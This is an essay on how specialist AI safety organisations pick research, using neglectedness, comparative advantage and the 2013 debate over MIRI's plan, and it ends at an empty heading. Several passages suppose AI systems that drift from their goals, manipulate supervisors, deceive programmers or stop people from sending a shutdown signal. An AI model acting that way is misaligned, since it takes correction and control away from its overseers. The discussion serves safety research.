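# What specialist AI safety organisations should work on: comparative advantage, neglected research and fallback measures

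## The choice and the terms for reasoning about it

Specialist AI safety organisations are usually nonprofits or public institutes whose main purpose is to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. They do not build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, which are made by a few large companies. Most of these organisations have a few dozen employees or fewer. Such a group could prove theorems about how an ideal reasoner would behave, write software that makes a model harder to steal, test other people's models for dangerous abilities, or prepare fallback measures, which limit the damage if the main plan for safe AI fails or comes too late. It has enough staff for only one or two of these, so it has to choose which work to give up.

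The decision depends heavily on what others are doing. Companies that build frontier models do a lot of safety work because customers won't pay for a model that ignores instructions or leaks their data, and because a public failure costs sales and invites regulation. They earn little from work that would help only in a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet. University researchers get jobs and grants by publishing, so they tend to favour questions that fit an existing discipline and can produce a paper before a student graduates. Governments answer to voters and can fund work that nobody could sell, but they often do so only once a danger is visible. There are plenty of exceptions, but these incentives are a rough first guide to what will get done without the specialists.

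Philanthropists pay for much of the rest. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list from 2026 whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that the largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. The list's totals are roughly $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice where one funder passes it to another. Foundations don't answer to customers or voters, so their aims follow those of their donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives priority to efforts to restrict AI. Schmidt Sciences pays for academic research. The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to enter the field with about $250 million in 2026, owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. A specialist organisation that depends on grants needs to check that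 it is choosing its own work and not leaving the choice to its funders.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Most of the vocabulary for this choice comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and economic reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the basic scheme around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford, gave it a formal version in late 2014. It splits the value of extra work on a problem into three ratios:

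- Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra person or dollar.

Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. This is marginal value, and it can differ enormously from the average value of all the effort so far. In the talk "Prospecting for Gold", Cotton-Barratt (2016) compared a small seam of gold near the surface with a large seam deep down. The first miner should go to the small seam and the next ten to the large one, so which seam has priority depends on whether one is placing a single miner or planning the whole expedition. A small safety organisation is nearly always deciding where to add a little effort, even if its founders got into the subject by thinking about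 what humanity as a whole should do.

Cotton-Barratt also preferred the word "uncrowdedness", since people use "neglected" both for a field with few workers and for a field that deserves more of them. The ambiguity matters when an organisation describes its own niche. In *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, said that it looked for "tractable and neglected" theoretical problems, and called itself the only organisation then specialising in long-term technical research on aligning AI with human values. The absence of other specialist organisations shows that the field was uncrowded, but whether it deserved more people depends on the work's importance and tractability. In 2013, MIRI had sketched a case for its kind of research as effective altruism, and had said that the most dubious premise was that such research was the most promising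 way to make the arrival of machine intelligence go better.

### Logarithmic returns

Write V for the good done, s for the share of the problem solved, and R for the resources spent on it so far. Then

dV/dR = (dV/ds) × (ds / d ln R) × (1/R)

where the factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the equation is mathematically trivial, since he had only multiplied by terms that cancel. It becomes useful when the middle factor stays roughly constant as R grows. Each doubling of resources then solves the same further share of the problem, so that s = k ln R + c for some constants k and c, and marginal value comes to importance × k / R.

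If two fields are equally important and equally tractable, but one has $1 million behind it and the other has $100 million, the next dollar does 100 times as much good in the small field. A gift of $10,000 enlarges the small field by 1 percent and the large one by a hundredth of a percent. If every doubling of funding solves a tenth of either problem, the gift solves about 0.14 percent of the small field's problem and 0.0014 percent of the large field's. The factor of 100 holds only at the margin. A grant of $10 million would make the small field eleven times its size and the large one a tenth bigger. Because ln 11 is about 25 times ln 1.1, that grant would do about 25 times as much good in the small field.

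We might expect logarithmic returns because people who enter a field take the easiest problems first. If problems differ in difficulty by many orders of magnitude, each further step of progress takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. In a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt proposed this as a rough "law" in the sense that Moore's law is one, and compared it with some data. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources for science grow exponentially, which is the pattern that logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States also fit this pattern, although other causes may be at work.

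The law fits worst in young fields, where specialists need it most. Cotton-Barratt expects it to fail at the very beginning and the very end of a field. He cites a count by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but closer to its square root in new ones. He adds that it is unclear how well such a count tracks progress. If the two fields above both followed a square root, the smaller one's advantage would be a factor of 10 instead of 100.

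*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, scores the three factors on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten. A problem that receives $1 million a year therefore scores four points higher on neglectedness than one that receives $100 million. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem beats another when their total scores differ by at least four points, and it treats a gap of three or less as a close call. The scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but 80,000 Hours does not believe the real differences are that large. It also assumes that any problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search has found otherwise, which is sensible because 1/R goes to infinity as R goes to zero.

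### Why an empty field may mislead

Some fields are empty because the problem is hopeless. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a perpetual motion machine, which would be very valuable but which hardly anyone is trying to build. 80,000 Hours counts neglect as a good sign only where others stay away for bad reasons, such as caring too little about future generations. It contrasts this with ageing, where few institutes work on the underlying causes, partly because many scientists think the task is very hard. In the example of the two fields, the small field's hundredfold advantage disappears if doubling resources solves only a hundredth as much of its problem as of the large field's, and spending figures alone would not reveal this. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a post on errors in such back-of-the-envelope calculations, warns that people may already have tried an approach and dropped it,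 in which case the lack of current work is evidence against it.

The same post shows how badly drawn boundaries can make a cause look better than it is. Suppose a problem is grouped with neighbouring problems that are together a thousand times as important, almost untouched and almost impossible to solve. If estimators assume, as they often do, that tractability varies by no more than a factor of 100 between problems, the enlarged cause will look at least ten times better than the original, even though the next dollar goes to exactly the same work. A safety organisation can easily make this mistake by taking the whole future of humanity as the importance of its problem, but counting only the handful of people who share its method as the resources. It can avoid this by counting only the part of the problem its method could affect. The post's author doubts, for instance, that any amount of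 technical alignment research could reduce the risk of rogue AI making the Earth uninhabitable for humans to about zero.

The calculation also has to account for work that others do for their own reasons. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort, and thinks most of the progress against ageing probably comes from ordinary biomedical research. It leaves indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and lowers the tractability score instead, reasoning that others will already have tried many of the promising ideas. In AI safety, indirect effort is the work companies do to make their products reliable, which may be a lot.

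Returns can also rise before they fall. A lone theorist may make no progress until a few colleagues can check proofs and argue. 80,000 Hours thinks rising returns are possible at very small scales, and more likely inside an organisation than across a whole problem. Cotton-Barratt took a similar view, adding that some smart people he knew thought he overstated diminishing returns. A later version of the framework, by William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder, replaces neglectedness with "leverage", the effect of existing work on the value of additional work, to cover constant and rising returns as well. If returns do rise at first, the earliest dollars in an empty field are worth less than the formula implies, unless more money follows.

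Finally, R does not account for people who enter the field later. An organisation's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if it does a piece of work and what would have happened anyway. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the full value of a result is the right measure only if nobody else could ever produce it; usually somebody does so later, and the early worker adds only a lead. Under logarithmic returns, this lead shrinks as the field grows. An extra $100,000 in a $1 million field puts it ahead by about a tenth of k, but once others have brought the field to $100 million, the same contribution leaves it ahead by about a thousandth of k.

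So early work is most valuable when somebody will need the results before many others join the field. As Cotton-Barratt said in the 2016 talk, people who start five years from now cannot help with a challenge that arrives next year. Early workers can also influence how many others join. 80,000 Hours has no general method for counting future effort and suggests looking at where resources are heading as well as where they are now. In AI safety, they are growing quickly. If the growth in the funders' estimates from 2025 to 2026 were spread evenly over the field, and if yearly spending is a reasonable proxy for R, the marginal dollar would lose more than two thirds of its value in one year.

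### Comparative advantage

Once an organisation has used marginal value to find which field most needs another worker, comparative advantage can help it decide who that worker should be. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo imagined that a quantity of cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, while a quantity of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal has the absolute advantage in both goods because it makes each with less labour. But the labour that makes the cloth could instead make nine eighths of the wine in Portugal and only five sixths of it in England. England gives up less wine to make the cloth, so it has the comparative advantage in cloth, and both countries gain if England trades cloth for Portuguese wine.

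Suppose now that a specialist organisation and a company can each spend a year on mathematical theory or on security tools, with these invented outputs:

| | Theory results in a year | Security tools in a year | Cost of one theory result | Cost of one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 4 | 2 | half a tool | 2 theory results |
| Company | 5 | 20 | 4 tools | a quarter of a theory result |

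The company is better at both. But it gives up 4 tools for each theory result it produces, while the specialist gives up only half a tool, so the specialist should do the theory. If it does, and the company builds tools, the pair end the year with 4 results and 20 tools. If the company produces the 4 results instead, that takes four fifths of its year and leaves time for only 4 tools. The specialist adds 2 tools, so the pair end the year with the same 4 results but only 6 tools, 14 fewer than before.

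The example also needs the value of a theory result relative to a tool, which people often leave out. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* points out that applying comparative advantage requires knowing demand as well as ability. If a theory result is worth less than half a tool, both parties should build tools. If it is worth more than 4 tools, both should do theory. The split in the example is best only between those values. The post also says that comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them, which seems fair for an organisation that has no idea how many tools a theory result is worth.

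The analogy with trade has a more serious flaw. Ricardo's merchants did not have to care about the total output of wine and cloth. Portuguese labour went into wine because wine paid better, and prices led to the division of labour that was good for everyone. Nobody obliges the company in the example to build 20 tools, and there may be no price that makes it want to. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives a small example of this problem. Carlie would produce 2 units of good in research and 7 in outreach, Dave would produce 1 and 4, and each job has room for one person. The total is highest, at 8, when Dave does research and Carlie does outreach. But if Dave is going into outreach whatever happens, Carlie would add nothing there and should take the research job, where she would produce 2.

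The specialist can be in Carlie's position. Suppose the company spends its whole year on products and builds no security tools. The specialist's two tools would then be the only ones, and the first two tools are presumably worth much more than the twenty-first and twenty-second. If each is worth more than two theory results, the specialist should build them, even though the company could have built them ten times as fast. Or the company may be about to publish the theorems the specialist had planned to prove, in which case the specialist would spend most of the year making them available only slightly sooner.

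The counterfactual also includes what displaced researchers do instead. 80,000 Hours advises job applicants to ask what the other candidates would do if turned down, and the same question applies to organisations. When a specialist takes over work that a company would otherwise have done, the company's researchers move to something else. If they move to a neglected safety problem, the specialist has done more good than its own results show. If they move to making the next model more capable, the specialist has in effect helped the company do that.

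According to 80,000 Hours, how far a specialist can rely on the division of labour depends on whether others know what is needed, will act on that knowledge, and agree about what is best. A specialist can't safely assume any of this about a competitive AI company, which keeps some of its plans secret and has customers to satisfy. The specialist has to work out what the company will do from its hiring, past behaviour and published research. Counts of papers by field help, but papers appear well after the decision to start the work, and the counts miss work that a company doesn't publish.

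## The 2013 dispute over the Singularity Institute's plan

The Singularity Institute, which renamed itself MIRI in 2013, had an ambitious plan and very few researchers to carry it out. It intended first to develop friendliness theory, a mathematical account of how an AI could keep goals that are good for humans however often it rewrote itself. It would then build an AI based on that theory before anyone else built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the range of human abilities. Much of the thinking behind the plan came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Institute in 2000.

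In January 2013, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala published *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. They argued that the Institute would probably lose this race and should put some of its effort into rougher safeguards for the AI that others would build. Yudkowsky replied at length, and the comments grew to many times the length of the post.

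### The case for stopgaps

Fox and Sotala accepted that the Institute led the world in friendliness theory, since almost nobody else was working on it, but they saw no reason why it would also lead in building AI systems. The AGI projects of the time, such as OpenCog, combined many methods that worked tolerably in practice, and nobody could prove how the combined system would behave. A team that uses such heuristic methods freely will normally finish before a team that must first prove how its system will behave.

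People at the Institute, however, had told Fox and Sotala that a safe design would also be the faster one to build, because making an AI safe forces its designers to settle basic questions of architecture that other projects were getting wrong. Fox and Sotala compared this hoped-for design with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which researchers had managed to scale down only into toy systems. They expected developers to introduce shortcuts and compromises when turning a theory into any working AI. A commenter who answered for the Institute conceded that its design would probably have no speed advantage, though the Institute could try for one.

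The proofs might also be wrong. A research assistant in cryptography, who agreed with Yudkowsky on most things, recalled a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal that failed when a student tried to implement it. Another commenter was more hopeful, because one group had built a prototype with functions similar to those of ordinary desktop software in about 20,000 lines of code instead of about 200 million. If an AI's core were that small, somebody might be able to verify it. One reply was that an AI may need many different parts, such as those for vision, memory and attention, and that correct code can still rest on a wrong picture of the world. Fox and Sotala concluded that even the Institute's own AI would need the protections that a heuristic AI needs, which would make stopgap work useful whoever builds advanced AI first.

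They put their preference into numbers. Suppose friendliness theory has a 10% chance of delivering complete safety, while a stopgap project has a 40% chance of delivering a measure that is 40% safe. If "40% safe" means a 40% chance that things go well, the theory is worth 0.10 and the stopgap 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. With both, things go badly only if both fail. If they fail independently, and each gets all the people and money it needs, the chance of a good outcome is

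1 − (0.90 × 0.84) = 0.244

Assuming that the theory and the stopgap succeed independently matters less than assuming that both are fully funded. The combined chance of success is 16% if the stopgap works in every case where the theory does, and 26% if they never work in the same case. But an organisation with a few researchers cannot fully fund both. Suppose work on the stopgap takes enough time away from the theory to lower the theory's chance of success from 10% to 9%. Adding the stopgap is still worthwhile if it has more than about a 1.1% chance of saving the situation (0.01 / 0.91). Fox and Sotala could therefore have been far too optimistic in their illustrative 40% figures and still have been right about what to do.

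Fox and Sotala allowed one exception. In a hard takeoff, the first AGI would almost immediately improve itself far beyond human control. If that was practically certain, only an AI with provably good goals would do, and the Institute should work on the theory however poor its chances. Fox and Sotala didn't think anyone could be so certain. They wrote that when people say 99% on intuition, it really means 70%, but they offered no data for that conversion. If the stopgap's 0.16 applies only where there is no hard takeoff, a 99% chance of one cuts it to 0.0016, which would make the stopgap hardly worth working on. A 70% chance cuts it to 0.048, and adding the stopgap would still raise the total from 0.10 to about 0.143.

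### Failures that compound

Yudkowsky called the post a straw man. He said that nobody at the Institute was holding out for perfect safety, but that heuristic safety was difficult. He said he had seen many ideas that he knew had no chance of working, though their inventors gave them a 40% chance.

His reason was self-modification. An AI that improves itself might change its own code a billion times, and each change could damage its goals. Let p be the chance of damage at one change, and suppose it is the same every time, whatever happened before. The chance that the goals survive n changes is

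(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

For a billion changes and a p of one in a billion, the chance of surviving them all is about 0.37. If p is one in a hundred million, it is about one in 22,000. Failure becomes nearly certain once np is large, though Yudkowsky's phrase that the separate chances "sum to ~1" isn't literally correct. For a 90% chance of surviving a billion changes, p has to be about one in ten billion. Testing could hardly establish a rate that low, because 95% confidence would require some 30 billion independent trials without a failure.

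Yudkowsky proposed removing the separate risk at each step. Software runs on a chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world, so an AI might be able to prove that its next version keeps the same goals before it switches over. The theory behind those proofs could still be wrong, but that risk would arise only once. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, the AI has a 90% chance of keeping its goals whether it rewrites itself ten times or ten billion times. Somebody content with a heuristic that had a 40% chance of working would never think hard enough to discover that the chance of disaster was close to 100%, not 60%.

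One commenter objected that the failures of a heuristic AI would have a common cause too, because its design either contains a flaw that occasionally damages its goals or doesn't. Suppose there is a 60% chance of such a flaw. Over a billion changes, the flawed design almost certainly fails and the sound one never does, so the chance of survival is still 40%. Early experience would help distinguish the two. If the flaw does damage in a fifth of all changes, ten clean changes in a row reduce the chance that it exists from 60% to about 14%. The commenter admitted that this catches only frequent failures. Ten changes would almost never reveal a flaw that strikes once in a million, even though it would almost certainly strike during the next billion.

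The same commenter noticed that p need not stay constant. An AI that grows more capable could use some of its new ability to make each further change safer. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with every change, the goals have about an 81% chance of surviving forever. The AI would have to want this from the start, though. It might instead accept a small constant risk to save computing time, in which case the original formula applies.

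Others said that errors can be found and repaired. The fourth or tenth generation of the system might fix a bug that the first designers missed, so nobody should assume that the bug would last through a billion revisions. If each step damages sound goals with probability p and repairs damaged ones with probability r, then in the long run the goals are sound for a share r / (p + r) of the time. With p at one in a hundred million and r at one in a million, that share is about 99%, compared with practically zero under the formula without repair.

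The reply was that r might be zero, because a bug in the part of an AI that decides what counts as a bug could cause it to add more of them. Repair also requires a target. Selection might keep pushing a faulty system towards being a competent agent, since incompetent ones fail, but not towards one particular goal. The AI could learn what its makers had intended, just as it learns the mass of the Moon, without caring about it.

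Most of these commenters accepted I.J. Good's picture of runaway self-improvement, and none of them had measurements of p, r or n. The billion changes were a round number. Yudkowsky showed that small risks become fatal if they are constant, independent and beyond repair, but it takes further argument to show that the risks in a heuristic AI would have these properties.

He also made an argument about how researchers learn, which does not depend on the formula. He advised anyone who hoped to add safety to an existing AI to isolate a subproblem and solve it in a way that let them know they had solved it. He thought people who collect overall schemes with a 40% chance of working don't develop skill, because nothing forces them to find out where the schemes fail. A researcher doing work for the Institute believed that stopgaps could teach something too, because helping the designers of heuristic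 AIs make them safer would give the Institute's people practical experience they would need if they ever had to implement their own theory.

### What a fallback is for

When someone asked for the backup plan in case a proof was wrong, a commenter gave the standard answer from computer security, which is to use several layers of protection. Confining the AI would be one layer. If three layers each fail 30% of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together 2.7% of the time. Another commenter expected an AI more intelligent than its designers to find a weakness shared by every layer, which would make three layers no better than one.

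If failures are independent, it is less likely that every step in a sequence will succeed, but more likely that at least one of several parallel safeguards will work. The compounding argument depends on failures being independent, while the case against layers depends on failures tending to occur together. Both assumptions might hold, but a person who believes both should have a reason for each.

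Yudkowsky did see a use for such safeguards as fallbacks to a core strategy, by which he meant one that could work from beginning to end. A fallback can warn the builders that the core strategy is failing while there is still time to abandon it, but this helps only if they are willing to stop. He feared that they would instead correct the particular fault, announce that the AI was back on track and carry on, which he considered suicidal.

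A commenter restated his view as a claim about what it would be right to build. He argued that well-designed goals could make an AI safe enough to justify building it, but that no set of defences could do this for an AI with badly designed goals. He considered it irrelevant that two defences are better than one. This is reasonable advice to the Institute about its own AI. But Fox and Sotala were mainly worried about other people's AI, which they expected to exist whether or not anybody could justify it. For a bystander who can't prevent the project, the useful comparison is between that AI with some defences and the same AI with none.

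Those other people would also have to use the safeguards. One commenter doubted that builders who didn't care about human survival would bother. Another replied that even a selfish builder wants enough control over the AI not to be killed by it. If half the relevant projects adopted a stopgap, Fox and Sotala's 0.16 would fall to 0.08. An organisation that works on fallback measures therefore has to know who its intended users are, while a group proving theorems for its own use can put that question off.

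The commenters also disagreed about how much a slow takeoff would help. If heuristic AIs were powerful for years before they became uncontrollable, stopgaps might contain them long enough for somebody to finish the theory. One commenter thought the theory had the same priority either way, because researchers can't debug an AI without an accurate idea of what it should be aiming at, and can't ask it to solve a problem they can't state. This commenter also argued that AIs with the wrong goals would eventually end up in control even without a sudden jump. The reply was that weak AIs could still serve as test beds, and perhaps as research assistants. Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, and Joel Pitt had proposed something similar in 2012.

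### Who should do the security work

One of the post's authors asked how much the Institute should invest in layers of protection. A commenter answered "Not much", unless the Institute began to write an actual AGI, in which case it should invest as heavily as anyone who understood the danger. The commenter said that many of the layers were ordinary computer security, and that academia and industry were adequately handling the more exotic ones, such as homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting them. The commenter also said that the Institute would struggle to find cryptographers good enough to advance the field, and concluded that its comparative advantage was in the strangest subjects, such as decision theory and utility functions (formal descriptions of what an agent wants).

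Fox and Sotala had made part of this argument. They had written that the people building heuristic AIs might be best placed to make them safe, while only the Institute was working on a formal theory. They still wanted the Institute to persuade those builders that safety mattered and to offer them theoretical insights they could use.

Replies to the commenter cited the 80/20 rule, which holds that a fifth of the effort often yields four fifths of the benefit. They argued that there might be some easy, useful work outside friendliness theory that no one else was doing at the time. Someone suggested publishing a few articles on how to apply known security techniques to AGI. These would be far less valuable than friendliness theory but also far easier, and their content was not too obvious to be worth stating.

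Taken literally, the 80/20 rule strongly supports moving some effort from theory to stopgaps. If the returns to both kinds of work follow a power law that fits the rule, the last fifth of the effort on theory adds only about 3% of what the theory could achieve, while the same effort spent on stopgaps achieves 80% of what they could. The switch is then worthwhile if stopgaps are worth more than about 4% as much as the theory. However, four fifths of a proof may be worth nothing, in which case all of the value depends on the last fifth of the effort. People who think of safety theory as one long proof will therefore disagree about the 80/20 rule with people who think of it as a collection of useful results, even if they agree about everything else in the dispute.

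Whether others had security in hand also depends on how broadly one defines security. Many people were working on computer security in 2013, but hardly anyone was writing about how to apply it to an AGI, and it was still uncertain whether industry would do so once there was something to protect. The commenter's remark about recruitment is harder to answer. But an organisation doesn't need to advance cryptography to write a few articles explaining what already exists, which might take one person some weeks.

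The timing of outreach was also in question. The commenter who answered for the Institute wanted to build relationships with the people who would be leading AGI research in 10 to 40 years, who were probably not the people leading it in 2013. The commenter thought that trying to convince many researchers at that stage might be premature, because the Institute would fail to convince even a tenth of the most intelligent AI researchers until it had clearer arguments and had made more visible progress on friendliness.

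### MIRI turns to technical research

By then the organisation was already shifting its focus from strategy research, on how the arrival of AGI might go and what to do about it, to technical research. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, made the change at the beginning of 2013. He explained his reasons that October in a long conversation with Yudkowsky and three outsiders, published as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

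Muehlhauser said the Institute had worked mostly on strategy, community building and rationality training for most of its history. This work had become less neglected because the Center for Applied Rationality, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were now doing it. But nobody else, he said, was going to make technical progress on friendly AI.

He gave several other reasons. Technical problems attracted more able people than strategic ones did, and he wanted those people to think about strategy as well. Academics were more interested in mathematics than in strategy. He also expected that only people trying to build the systems could answer some strategic questions. One example was how many AI designs close to a friendly one would be worse for us than an AI that turned everything into paperclips, a question that later mattered to work on fail-safe measures.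 These reasons would still be fairly strong if no AI ever used the theorems, but weaker if the theorems attracted the wrong people.

Yudkowsky argued more simply that MIRI should handle the problem because civilisation wasn't doing so and he didn't expect that to change. He had never had much hope of approaching a careless AGI project 30 years later with results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked with great concern for safety from the beginning, though not necessarily "in MIRI's basement". This view gave little role to the stopgaps Fox and Sotala had in mind.

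### Whether safety has to come first

The three outsiders were unconvinced. Holden Karnofsky had spent more time evaluating the Institute than anyone else at GiveWell, and had explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it to donors. The other two were Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

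Muehlhauser agreed with Fox and Sotala that the quickest route to AGI was probably a patchwork of machine learning and narrower programs. He and Yudkowsky thought that nobody could make such a system safe after building it. Autopilot software, for example, has a different architecture from software that was only meant to work, because its designers need certain guarantees from the start.

Steinhardt saw more of a sliding scale, in which the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Building it in from the beginning requires the least technical work but the most outreach, because somebody has to persuade the builders to start again on a different foundation. MIRI, a small organisation outside the companies, had chosen the approach that required the most cooperation from builders, unless it built the AI itself. It had little hope of persuading the builders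 or finishing before them.

Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system as good as human vision inside a friendly AI if Google had built it with statistical methods that no one fully understood. Yudkowsky said he basically would, provided that the learning algorithm was well understood and the system only formed beliefs about the world. He was nervous about parts that chose actions, and very nervous about parts that chose changes to the AI itself. So the claim that safety must come first now applied only to the core of the system, and most of the machine could be the ordinary machine learning that others were already developing.

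They then argued about whether testing could verify that core. Yudkowsky said that if a thousand draws from a barrel were fine, he would trust the next draw from the same barrel, but a superintelligent AI would be acting in circumstances unlike any in its tests. He imagined an AI that had made people happy in 10,000 trials, when that was its only way of making them smile. Once it was powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it would do that instead.

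Steinhardt and Amodei thought this AI was strangely built, because the world changes all the time and a system that relied on such a brittle connection would have broken down long before it became dangerous. Amodei suggested that safety and competence might go together to some extent. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example fully understood the difference between smiles and happiness, but its programmers had misunderstood its goal. He said that an AI has to work to be safe, but can work without being safe.

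This led him to a better answer to the commenters who had expected errors to be repaired. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, so the parts of the system that still work can detect the error. He called this "reality bites back". If a tenth of its goals change, nothing in the world contradicts the new ones, so the unchanged parts can't detect that anything is wrong. In the repair formula, r may be large for beliefs and close to zero for goals. This is a good argument against relying on the AI to correct itself, but a weaker one against relying on people who can inspect and change it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because AIs were easier to make transparent than he thought.

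Karnofsky objected to the timing. He considered the problem even harder than Yudkowsky did, at least with the tools of 2013. He therefore wanted to leave much of it until researchers could experiment on more advanced AI and use it to help, rather than rely on pure theory. Yudkowsky answered that keeping humans in charge of the process was not yet a plan. Someone would have to say how the AI would learn from its supervisors without manipulating them, and he expected to find a fatal flaw in any proposal they made.

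Steinhardt expected people to have good commercial reasons to work out how an AI could learn complicated goals that nobody can write down. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on this, Steinhardt knew of research in which programs inferred a driver's preferences from their steering, but of nobody working on the general problem. Yudkowsky said he believed this would still be true in 30 years. Within ten years, companies were routinely training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Yudkowsky had also expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction, and the same models count against that. He was most worried about whether such training would still work in an AI far more capable than its trainers, and the models' success so far doesn't test that.

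### Whether mathematicians were the right recruits

Muehlhauser wanted the most intelligent people he could find. Steinhardt thought this oversimplified, since people have different skills and he wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the job. Karnofsky advised MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI and less with whichever academics would pay attention. He thought the problem was too big for a team that Yudkowsky had picked and trained, and that it needed a field like string theory, with a large and varied community of brilliant people.

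Yudkowsky said he would find this more attractive if he could picture how it would end well. He asked how everybody could come to know how to build a friendly AI without somebody having learned, five years earlier, how to build an unfriendly one. He estimated that only a tenth of the work concerned goals, and that the rest was about building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard. He thought much of this would be just as useful to careless people. Muehlhauser, who said that engaging academia was a large part of his daily work, thought the real disagreement was about which academics to approach and how much to do in public.

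Yudkowsky also doubted that newcomers would do the work well. In his experience, people who invented schemes for friendly AI did not immediately try to break them, as people who invent systems in computer security do. Karnofsky's simpler explanation was that newcomers didn't take the subject seriously yet. Plenty of fields attracted silly remarks from people with a passing interest before those fields gained some standing and good people joined. Amodei added that it was circular to judge outsiders only by their performance on a subject whose importance was in dispute. No group of established AI researchers had yet spent serious time on the problem, so neither side had a fair test to cite.

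The shortage of recruits affected what MIRI studied. Much of its mathematics then concerned the Löbian obstacle, named after Löb's theorem. Roughly, a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so an AI that reasons within such a system has trouble justifying its trust in a successor that reasons in the same way. Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI considered solving this a necessary step towards safe AI, but Yudkowsky said that it might not be an obstacle to AI at all. He valued the problem because he could state it crisply enough for other people to work on, and he found such problems extremely difficult to produce. He thought that stating this one was perhaps half the work of solving it.

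Choosing problems because they suit mathematicians is a sensible way to pick a first exercise for new colleagues, but it is a risky way to choose a research programme, because the mathematicians it attracts will then need more problems of the same kind. Steinhardt was much more interested in how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire goals that nobody had written into it, and he offered to write up why that mattered. Amodei thought a clear explanation in plain English would be enough, and that capable people would find the precise questions themselves. Yudkowsky expected that they wouldn't, and Steinhardt agreed with him that a problem already made precise would attract more of them.

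They tried it immediately on a problem Yudkowsky proposed, which was to design an AI that pursues a goal but has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt suggested an AI that pursues its goal as well as it can under a fixed rule that it shuts down on a given signal. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an AI might obey the signal and still prevent anyone from sending it. Steinhardt agreed, and said that this harder version of the problem depended on several others, beginning with how to describe an AI that is part of the world it reasons about. He thought the harder version was important, but not the right thing to work on yet.

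## MIRI's formal theory programme and its outside reviews

By the end of 2014, MIRI had a written plan for the technical research it had turned to the year before. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, how to specify goals that are good for people, and how to make the agent cooperate when its programmers correct their own mistakes. MIRI added six supporting papers on particular topics. In 2016 it renamed the plan "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a second research programme, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

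The revised version, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), opens with four tests for choosing topics. A topic had to contain concrete problems on which researchers could make progress immediately. It had to be uncrowded, and ordinary AI research had to be unlikely to solve it. The results had to help people design aligned systems in particular, since many researchers were already working on intelligent systems in general. Finally, it had to be work that nobody could safely delegate to an AI later. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification "absolutely crucial" but left it out, mainly because an active community was already studying it. They included the problem of making an AI accept correction, because nobody should delegate that to an AI with a motive to deceive its programmers.

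This plan focused on work that others would leave undone. Soares and Fallenstein counted a problem as tractable if somebody could start work on it, without considering how much of the problem further work would solve. They also asked whether a solution would be useful for alignment, but not how useful it would be compared with other work.

Soares and Fallenstein expected readers to object that much of the plan sounded like general AI theory. They answered with an analogy to chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can finish that search, but programmers who know what it would find can judge whether a shortcut approximates it well. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equally clear account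 of ideal reasoning before anyone had to trust an AI that relied on shortcuts.

Soares and Fallenstein responded to the concern that the work might turn out to be irrelevant by saying that anything done in advance carries this risk, and that starting early was wiser than trying to produce all the theory at the last minute. That is a good reply to people who would otherwise do nothing, but it doesn't help anyone choose between this theory and other early work. A reader who commented on *MIRI's technical research agenda* objected, much as Karnofsky had in 2013, that a useful theory of safety might have to wait for more advanced AI.

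### The problems in the plan

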